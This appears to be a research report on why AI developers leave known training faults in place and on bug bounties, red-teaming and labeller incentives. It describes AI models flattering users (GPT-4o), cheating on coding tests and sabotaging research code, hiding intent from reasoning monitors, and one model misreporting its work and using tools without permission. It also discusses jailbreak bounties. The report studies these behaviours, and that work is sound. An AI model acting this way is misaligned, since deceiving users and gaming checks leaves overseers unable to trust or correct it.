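An audit can show that labels were wrong, but seldom whether anyone knew at the time. Reports from developers and accounts from the people who write the labels sometimes show this. To tell a deliberate choice from an oversight, an outsider has to learn who noticed the error and when, what the developer then did, and how much time or money a repair would have taken, which is the detail most often missing.

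### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

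Before launching an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, gave the model to a small number of users and asked expert testers to try it. The evaluations generally looked good and the users liked the model. Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, but decided to launch it.

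The testers knew of the error only in a weak sense, because they suspected a problem with the model but nobody had connected it to the thumbs-up signal. The user trial was also poorly suited to settling the matter, since it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal had trained the model to win the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both the signal and the trial. The testers were a more independent check, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers letting the automated evaluations and user trials overrule them the biggest mistake.

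OpenAI has not quantified the harm of delaying the release. In general, a delay is worthwhile if the chance that the testers are right, multiplied by the harm of a bad launch, exceeds the harm of the delay. If a bad launch would do ten times as much harm as a delay, a suspicion with more than a 10% chance of being right is enough. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it may have thought a bad launch would do little harm.

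The launch was also easy to reverse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that can undo a release in a day risks little by launching with doubts, although its users bear the harm in the meantime. OpenAI later described the launch as the wrong call and promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability. Until then it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop launches.

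### A reward for goblins

The next case is more trivial, but there is better evidence that OpenAI knew of the fault. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal used to train it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many as other responses.

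In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the faulty reward signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees began testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI patched the problem by adding an instruction to Codex.

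This was probably the right choice under the rule for repairs, because an instruction costs almost nothing, another training run for a flagship model costs a great deal, and a stray mention of goblins does little harm. It is more worrying that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples or preference data.

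The audits of preference data could show only that new datasets copy errors from old ones. Here a developer traced a single fault from a reward signal into other styles of answer, which was possible because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to search for. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, the overconfidence could spread in the same way but be harder to detect.

### Rewards that could see the model's reasoning

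Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If the reward depends on this reasoning, a model may learn to make it look innocent while misbehaving. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought during training, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have graded it by accident. Two pieces from Redwood Research cover these accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's.

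| Models | How the reward came to depend on the reasoning | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to prevent it | Not a technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A second technical error | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview |
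| Several OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | AI graders could read the reasoning | Some training runs |

Anthropic described the first technical error in Opus 4.6's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, so it knew of the error when it launched the model. The error affected so few samples that another round of training would have been hard to justify, although errors near the end of training can have a disproportionate effect.

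The second error went unnoticed for a long time, so Anthropic didn't knowingly leave it in. But the earlier incidents had shown that this kind of mistake could happen, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error. Redwood estimates, in what it calls wild speculation, that one person could have noticed the second error in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check for later models.

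The arithmetic supports the first part of that estimate. If 8% of samples contain the fault, 100 random samples will include at least one faulty sample more than 99.9% of the time. At a rate of 0.01%, they will include one only about 1% of the time, and a reviewer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of including one. A modest audit would have exposed the common error, as long as the reviewer knew to look for it, but missing the rarer one is understandable. Redwood Research adds that a developer may have no representative sample to audit before the first model trains on a new set of tasks.

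Anthropic may have had little reason to look. Redwood Research notes that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. In the terms used for the developer's choice, L was small for Anthropic at the time. It could grow if Anthropic used these models' reasoning to start training later ones, which might then inherit a habit of leaving things out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause.

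OpenAI found its own cases with a new automated search after releasing the models. It saw no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy and began work on better internal processes. The Redwood reviewer, who had discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with the analysis.

### Faults that developers leave in on purpose

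A developer that finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning may decide not to penalise it. In March 2025, OpenAI argued that penalising such thoughts may improve results in the short run, but does not end all the misbehaviour and can teach the model to hide its intent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

In effect, the developer gives up one correction to keep an easy way of finding other errors. *CoT Monitoring*, the OpenAI paper behind the recommendation, found that GPT-4o, with only a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting cheating in another model's reasoning. The model in training had to make a program pass its tests, and it learned to subvert the tests instead. OpenAI reports that two such tricks worked in nearly all of its training environments, and that the team noticed both during training.

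Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place. The developer knows that the model can earn rewards by cheating, and changes the instructions to allow cheating during training. The aim is to keep the model from learning to deceive and disobey in general, which it may do if it cheats against instructions. A model that has permission to cheat learns something narrower about that task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used real coding environments from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They first taught a model about the available tricks, either through invented documents or in its instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to use the tricks and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users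 and trying to sabotage research code.

The researchers then changed one line of the instructions to present the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has since used this technique in training its Claude models, in case cheating gets past other safeguards.

Adding a line of instructions is far cheaper than finding every weakness in a large collection of program tests. But it lowers L, the harm from each error, without lowering the number of errors, so it also weakens the case for repairs. Say an exploitable test does $50 of harm, $40 from broader misbehaviour and $10 from rewarding code that doesn't work. If the added line cuts the harm from broader misbehaviour by 80%, the total falls to $18. A $30 repair is then no longer worthwhile, and the policy continues to be rewarded for broken code.

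The experiment was designed to produce cheating, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary training. Blocking the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked, so the result doesn't show that leaving a faulty test in place is better than fixing it when a fix is practical.

### What labellers report about their own work

Labellers can know that their ratings are unreliable without knowing which ones are wrong. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, based on a survey of 160 workers and 15 long interviews. In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Many tasks come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given estimates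 felt they were often too short for accurate work.

The effect on care depends on how the vendor pays. Suppose it pays for only five minutes per comparison, at the survey's median wage of $15 an hour. A labeller who takes eight minutes to check the facts earns $1.25, or about $9.40 an hour. A labeller may therefore know that three more minutes would improve the rating and reasonably decide not to spend them.

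Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median 29 paid hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the effective wage from $15 to about $13.60, and eight reduce it to about $11.80. A worker who has waited that long for tasks has a strong reason to get through them quickly.

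The survey measured workers' opinions of their conditions, not the accuracy of their labels. A union and an advocacy group ran it, and Communications Workers of America invites data workers to send in their stories. Nobody keeps a register of these workers from which to draw a random sample, and people with grievances are probably more willing to take part. The figures are therefore good evidence that these problems exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

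According to a news summary on Slashdot, a contract worker for the labelling vendor Appen wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Labellers who see a problem usually can't fix it themselves, because the vendor and its client set the pace.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors hired to rate and improve ChatGPT's answers had been fired for using AI to do the work. He spoke to three people on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One source claimed that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

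OpenAI's projects have checkers who look for AI-written work. The documents tell them to look for an overall pattern, with signs that can include repetitive wording and very fast work. They are told not to use AI or AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable. Checkers must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because contractors who know the signs can hide them, much as Munich's fare dodgers learned to recognise inspectors.

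Mercor, which employed two of the sources, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Removing a worker prevents further bad ratings from them but leaves the old ones in the data unless somebody discards or replaces them. That may be expensive, because a worker caught in June could have been submitting AI-written ratings since January. Comparing contractors' ratings won't expose errors they share because they used the same AI model.

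A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices add noise, but if the contractor can reliably identify the worse answer, choosing it cancels the work of 1.25 colleagues who are right 90% of the time. One such person among hundreds does little damage, as the contractor suspected. An accuracy bonus of the usual size seems unlikely to change the mind of someone who wants the model to fail.

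All four sources were anonymous. In his article, Cox asks people who review prompts to contact him, and those who answer such requests are unlikely to be typical. Low wages also can't explain every case. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists who train models for $150 an hour or more but remain easy to replace. At that rate, a worker has much more to lose if caught, but also gains much more from each hour of work that an AI model can do.

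### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI found faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October, and cancelled the release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal), Zeff (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone than the previous model to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

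Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model wasn't reliable enough to release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI chose instead to work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

In April 2025, GPT-4o's testers had only a vague unease to set against good results. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, had failed tests designed to measure the problem, and those tests could now stop a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, describes evaluations of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want from it) that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely inside the company.

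OpenAI may also have lost less by giving up the release than it seems. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, followed by two smaller models, so it had new products to sell. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, estimates that most of GPT-6.1's training took no more than a week. If so, OpenAI lost far less than it would have by abandoning a run of several months. The potential harm had also grown, since a model that acts alone with access to people's accounts can do more damage than one that flatters them.

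Jain described faults in the model's behaviour without tracing them to any particular reward. Shelving the model protected users from those faults, but a developer that leaves the cause in its feedback signal could train the same behaviour into the next model, as happened with the goblins.

### What these cases can show about motive

A developer's decision is usually compatible with several motives. OpenAI might have launched the GPT-4o update because it calculated that a delay would be worse than the likely harm, because it trusted its user trials, or because it was in a hurry. Its motive for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is equally unclear. Zeff places that decision after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, when another incident would have been damaging for OpenAI, so concern for users and for the company's reputation would have led to the same choice.

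It is hard to separate these explanations using accounts a company writes afterward, because the company already knows the outcome and has a reputation to protect. A note from before the launch, estimating the chance of harm and the downsides of waiting, would be much better evidence, but none of these cases includes one. The cases can show that somebody knew of or suspected a fault, but whether leaving it was "rational" has to be inferred from rough guesses about the downsides.

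Published cases are also a biased sample. If developers left 100 known faults in their training in a year and ten did serious harm, outsiders might hear of eight of those ten, because serious harm is hard to hide, but only nine of the other 90. Nearly half of the published cases would then involve serious harm, although only a tenth of all cases did. Developers can create the opposite bias by volunteering only the faults that they fixed or that proved harmless.

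When a developer reports no error, even specialists can wrongly conclude that it made none. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for letting its rewards depend on its models' reasoning, and congratulated OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the same mistake. OpenAI then disclosed that it had also made the mistake. Anthropic had looked worse partly because it had reported more. Redwood Research also thanked Anthropic for its openness and encouraged it to continue. If disclosure brings only criticism, developers have a reason to disclose less or to stop looking for errors.

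OpenAI discovered its accidental grading because it had built a system to search for it. A developer without such a system could have made the same error and truthfully reported that it knew of no errors. Outsiders could compare developers more fairly if each published the faults it found, how many training runs it searched, and how it searched them.

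## Field data from red-teaming and bug bounties

Outsiders can look for faults that a developer has missed or kept to itself. Some developers hire red-teamers for a fixed period. Many also run a bug bounty, which pays people who report a qualifying flaw. Software companies ran bounties long before AI companies did, and their records show how skilled people respond when a company pays more for finding errors.

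### From a finding to a correction

A finder searches for a flaw and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it. The developer's staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. If it is, engineers repair it, which for an AI model may mean further training. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The developer adds the reported jailbreaks to the training data for the model and its filters, and updates both every 24 hours.

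Bounties usually pay only for the first valid report, so the search is the finder's biggest risk. Suppose the reward is $50,000 and the finder could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. A 200-hour search means giving up $20,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least 40%. The reward must rise as flaws become rarer, as it must for people who check an improving AI. Writing the report takes more time, and someone who happens to find a flaw worth $100 may not spend an afternoon documenting it.

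The developer pays for triage whether or not a report is sound, and it may find that a repair costs more than the flaw. It may also have good reason to wait for a broader fix. In May 2026, Anthropic said in its bounty policy that it was working on a broad fix for a known class of flaws that let its coding tool run commands without the user's permission. It still welcomed reports of such flaws but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates. One broad fix may well be cheaper than many small ones, but until it is ready, finders have little reason to report variants, including any that the fix would miss.

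### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the reward for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The data cover 957 confirmed vulnerabilities reported by 487 people. For comparison, the researchers used two other Google bounties whose rewards had stayed the same.

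| Vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 35 | About 48 | – | – |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Google also received three more reports a month about its most sensitive systems. The comparison bounties showed no significant change in any category.

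The evidence that money caused the increase is strongest for the most sensitive systems, where the reward rose most. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for those systems (p = 0.028), but couldn't confirm one for all vulnerabilities together. They caution that something else may have changed at the same time.

The number of severe flaws found responded less to the higher rewards than the headline result suggests. It rose by only 55%, while the average payment for one more than tripled. Google also paid the higher rate for flaws it would have heard about anyway. Its monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, so if the new rewards caused the whole increase in flaws found, each additional one cost about $17,100. That is more than twice the average reward, though it may still be a bargain for a company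 whose systems serve billions of people.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Established participants also turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who respond to pay, from people who report flaws they happen to come across. This may partly explain why Google's bounty increase had a clearer effect than the small bonuses in crowdworker experiments. A bounty can attract better people and change what they work on, while a bonus for an assigned task can only make the same people try harder. However, if the productive newcomers came from other companies' bounty programs, those programs lost some of what Google gained.

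### A race against attackers

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bounty as a race. Honest researchers and attackers look for the same severe flaws, and whoever finds one first gets the whole prize. A researcher's expected gain is

K × q × (p + r) − cost of effort

where K is the chance that the software still contains a severe flaw at release, q is the chance that this researcher finds it first, p is the bounty and r is the value of the reputation it brings. An attacker makes the same calculation with the profit from exploiting the flaw in place of p + r. The company's expected cost from severe flaws is

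K × (A × D + E × p)

where A is the chance that an attacker wins the race, E is the chance that a researcher does, and D is the damage from an attack. A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, which raises E and lowers A. If D is $100,000 and p is $10,000, the company saves $90,000 each time a researcher finds a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found first.

Gal-Or and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a bounty raises the company's profit. In a private bounty, the company does best to invite fewer experts than the attackers it expects. They also find that a bounty reduces the value of further testing before release, so the company releases its product earlier, and the product can have more undiscovered flaws. They stress that earlier release makes practical sense only if the company can process reports and deliver fixes quickly, and they recommend bounties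 as an addition to internal testing.

### Cheap reports, expensive triage

The original model leaves out the cost of reading reports. Most reports to Google's bounties led to no confirmed bug even before AI tools made reports easy to write. If assessing a report costs $100 and one in five is genuine, the company spends $500 on triage for each real flaw. If a surge in AI-written reports lowers the share to one in fifty, it spends $5,000, although the bounty hasn't changed. A false report takes an AI model moments to write, but a reviewer may need hours to establish that the flaw doesn't exist.

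Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe how bounty platforms have responded. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one earns a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Other bounties require a working demonstration of the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

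A deposit deters spam because spammers are usually wrong. Suppose the reward is $500 and an AI-written report has a 1% chance of being valid. Sending the report gains $5 on average and costs almost nothing. If the sender must put down a $50 deposit and loses it on rejection, sending the report loses $44.50 on average. An honest researcher with a 70% chance of being right expects $350 in rewards, which leaves $20 if the work costs $330. The $50 deposit reduces that gain to $5 on average, and a $100 deposit would turn it into a $10 loss. Cantina refunds deposits on reports that it rejects but considers honest, which helps if researchers trust it to tell honest reports from spam.

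Demanding proof can also turn away honest finders. In a case that Oyama and colleagues cite, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack, and closed the reports without paying.

Oyama and colleagues add the burden of the rules and the cost of triage to the race. Researchers take part only if their expected gain covers the burden, and the company pays for triage in proportion to how much researchers search. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules don't affect them. In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The published costs imply that the chance of an attacker reaching a remaining flaw first rises from about 58% to 81%. Expected damage goes up by 3.6 units and bounty payments go down by 2.4, leaving the company 1.2 units worse off before counting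 triage.

The rules also cut triage by about 60%, so they pay for themselves if the company had been spending at least 2 units on it, or about 15% of its combined losses from attacks and bounties. The threshold is higher for companies that would suffer more from an attack. A platform might not notice the harm, because each remaining researcher faces less competition and wins more often.

This result depends on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that can adjust its bounty never gains from the rules, because it can reduce the number of researchers by paying less. The race may also be less close than the model assumes. In data from the research organisation RAND, two parties rarely found the same vulnerability within 90 days, although the overlap reached about 40% over 14 years.

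AI-written reports prompted this research, but the model doesn't include worthless reports. It counts what a company loses when the rules drive away honest researchers but not what it gains when they stop spam, so it can't show whether the current rules are worthwhile. It does show that a filter that removes only worthless reports would be better than a barrier everyone has to cross, if someone could make the filter accurate enough.

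### Faults that are harder to define and repair

Google's result probably carries over to AI in one respect, since skilled people can choose which company's models to test just as they choose which software to test. It is less clear what a company should pay them for, because reviewers may not agree on whether an AI model's answer is a flaw, whereas they can usually agree on whether a software flaw lets an outsider read private data. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic about a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Moussouris, a security expert who said Anthropic wasn't paying her, thought the report showed "the model working as intended".

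Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and discover. A jailbreak's score can fall without anyone fixing it. One that helps an attacker find a flaw no other tool can find may score highly, but its score drops to zero once ordinary scanners can find the same flaw.

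AI faults are also harder to reproduce, because a model can respond differently to the same input. OpenAI (2026) runs a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent. These attacks qualify only if they work at least half the time. This rule saves reviewers from investigating rare events, but an attack that works one time in ten could still harm about 100 of every 1,000 people it reached.

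Fixing a software bug normally leaves the rest of the program working, but blocking a jailbreak often requires stricter filters that also stop some legitimate requests. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepts that it blocks some harmless work. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions ran without the safeguards switching to a less capable model. If a stricter filter interrupted one more session in 100, the disruption to users could outweigh the harm from a minor jailbreak, in which case leaving the jailbreak unfixed would be better.

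The race model fits AI less well for a similar reason. In that model, the company notices when an attacker exploits a flaw and then fixes it. An AI developer may never notice that someone has used a jailbreak, and blocking one version may leave others working.

### What AI laboratories pay for

The main public bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic exclude ordinary jailbreaks, but both companies have separate arrangements for the kinds they consider most dangerous. OpenAI did not give amounts when it announced its safety bounty, but SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its private biology bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards across a whole set of questions.

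| Bounty | What it covers | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, including hijacked agents | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards, by accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Not stated in its policy |
| Anthropic cyber-jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Not stated in its announcement |

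Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier campaign in which the company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a then-unreleased system.

OpenAI will also consider rewards for other flaws that lead directly to harm, if there are specific steps it could take to fix them. This condition makes sense for a developer, which gains little from paying for reports it can't act on. But it gives finders less reason to look for the flaws that are hardest to fix, so the developer learns less about them.

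A bounty can require many hours of review and still find nothing. SC Media reports that a private bounty before Fable 5's release attracted 2,000 submissions and yielded no jailbreaks. Reviewing them would have taken 500 hours at 15 minutes each. Other outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks, and one group, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get its result. A bounty that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that no flaws exist, and weaker evidence if participants expected to earn nothing and gave up early.

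### Time, pay and instructions

Organisers of red-teaming exercises decide how long people search and what they look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks, and their pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals.

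A developer that books only short testing sessions will mostly learn about flaws that are easy to find. If a tester needs 20 hours on average to find a certain flaw, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, they have about a 2% chance of finding it in a 30-minute session and about a 39% chance in a ten-hour one.

Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. To test whether the wording mattered, Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts against five models. Attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad area of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower area, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. Attempts succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without)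 and less often when they defined the harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without).

The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Each of the five original texts either had these features or didn't, so other differences between the texts could explain the gaps. The attackers were AI agents, and an AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies of people.

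Even so, an exercise can't be expected to reveal harms that testers weren't asked to look for. The area of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model. Rewriting the instructions is an easy way to find more faults, but a developer that would rather not know about them can ask a narrow question and truthfully report that its testers found little. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the instructions, or at least describe them, alongside the results.

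### Testers who gain from a release

Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers may search less hard if they work for the developer, own shares in it or want to avoid interfering with a launch. Suppose a tester holds $200,000 of shares and expects a delayed release to reduce their value by 2%. Reporting a serious flaw that delays the release would then cost the tester $4,000, which is more than a $1,000 bonus for finding one. The tester could avoid that loss by stopping the search a day early, without hiding anything.

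In their example, the developer hires contractors who own no shares and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for showing that the risk is high. It also runs a bounty that pays only for successful attacks. The flat wage keeps the contractors on the job even when safeguards are good. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others. That should discourage idleness, but if successes are very rare, the developer may drop people who were just unlucky.

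The developer has a conflict of interest too, because it decides whether a report counts, how serious the flaw is and what to pay. It often controls publication as well. Anthropic asks finders to keep a flaw secret until it gives written confirmation, and participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak could help people misuse the model, but it also removes a source of pressure to fix the flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues cite an earlier study that found software companies released patches faster after a flaw became public.

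### Reported flaws and repaired flaws

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published bounty terms don't give the share of reported flaws that the companies have repaired. In their main results, Wang and colleagues count confirmed vulnerabilities at Google, not how many the company fixed. Without repair figures, outsiders can't tell whether a larger bounty leads to more corrections or only to a longer list of known errors.

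For AI models, such figures would also need a definition of "repaired". A new filter might reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 2% without eliminating it. Five failed attempts would be weak evidence that the jailbreak no longer worked, because at a 2% success rate, all five would fail about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 2%. A developer could publish the number of valid reports it received, the share it acted on within 90 days, and each attack's success rate before and after the repair.

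## Trials of payment and audit designs meant to make correction worthwhile

A bounty pays outsiders for flaws they choose to report. Developers also need their own labellers and AI checkers to read ordinary work closely, and paying them for accuracy becomes very expensive as errors become rare. Researchers have proposed several solutions, but have tested them mainly with simulated workers, one small survey and a few training runs.

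### Planting errors on purpose

A developer can make errors common enough to be worth looking for by adding some itself. Yin and colleagues call these additions sentinel tasks, and their scheme has three steps:

1. For each task, the developer decides at random, with probability ρ, to show the worker an AI suggestion that it knows is wrong.
2. The worker reviews every task without knowing which ones are sentinels.
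3. The developer pays a fixed fee for each task and a bonus b for each sentinel that the worker corrects.

In the simple model used earlier, effort e corrects a share e of the wrong suggestions and costs the worker e²/2. The worker expects a bonus of ρ × b × e, so the best level of effort is ρ × b. If 5% of tasks are sentinels (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus b is 10, effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.25 per task. The scheme keeps working as the AI improves because neither number depends on how often the AI makes errors of its own.

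Paying for corrections of natural errors would cost the same per task as using sentinels, but the bonus has to grow as errors become rarer, and the developer has to verify each claimed correction. Sentinels allow a smaller bonus because they give overseers more chances to earn it, and the developer already knows the right answers.

Natural errors are still expensive to find. Of 10,000 tasks, 9,500 are ordinary, and if 1% of those have wrong suggestions, the worker corrects about 48 of the 95 errors. The bonuses come to 2,500, or about 53 per natural error corrected. If only 0.1% of suggestions are wrong, the cost per correction rises to about 526. A developer that loses less from each error than it costs to correct one should still leave the errors alone.

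Yin and colleagues also calculate how much effort to buy when the developer uses the labels to estimate an average, such as the share of voters who approve of a speech. In the simple model, with the sentinel rate held constant, the best effort is the square root of the fixed fee. A fee of 0.25 gives the effort of 0.5 in the example, and the developer then spends as much on bonuses as on fees. A higher fee justifies more effort because each additional label costs more.

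They tested the scheme, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, on an American election survey and a set of protein data. It matched the precision of the alternatives with about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data. The workers were simulated and followed the effort formula by design, so a developer could expect these savings if real people behaved the same way. In another test, the simulated workers put in only 25–75% of the predicted effort, and the estimates were still more precise than those from the other methods.

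The model assumes that workers never change a correct suggestion, so it leaves out an easy way to cheat. When a label has only two possible values, a worker could reverse every suggestion without reading it. That worker would collect the bonus on every sentinel, earning 0.5 per task instead of 0.25, and would make nearly all the ordinary labels wrong. To prevent this, the developer could mix in suggestions it knows are correct and reduce the bonus of anyone who changes them.

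Workers may also learn to recognise sentinels. If they spot 80% of the planted errors at a glance, only about 1% of the remaining tasks are sentinels, so effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The workers still collect the bonus for each planted error they spot, so the developer's expected bonus payment rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 per task.

To make sentinels harder to recognise, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people corrected in the past. But these include only mistakes that somebody noticed. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most mistyped numbers but missed most errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Sentinels built from past corrections would therefore include too many typing errors, and workers would learn to look for those.

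### Golden questions and a pass mark

Golden questions are items with known answers that a developer hides among ordinary ones to estimate how carefully a labeller works. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues analyse, the developer uses n golden questions, pays every labeller a base wage, and adds a bonus for those whose estimated care passes a threshold.

More golden questions make the estimate more reliable, but they also change how the labeller behaves. If the labeller's care stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially with the number of questions. But a labeller who is almost certain to pass can save effort by taking slightly less care. The developer therefore has to set the pass mark close to the level of care it wants, where luck can still affect whether the labeller passes.

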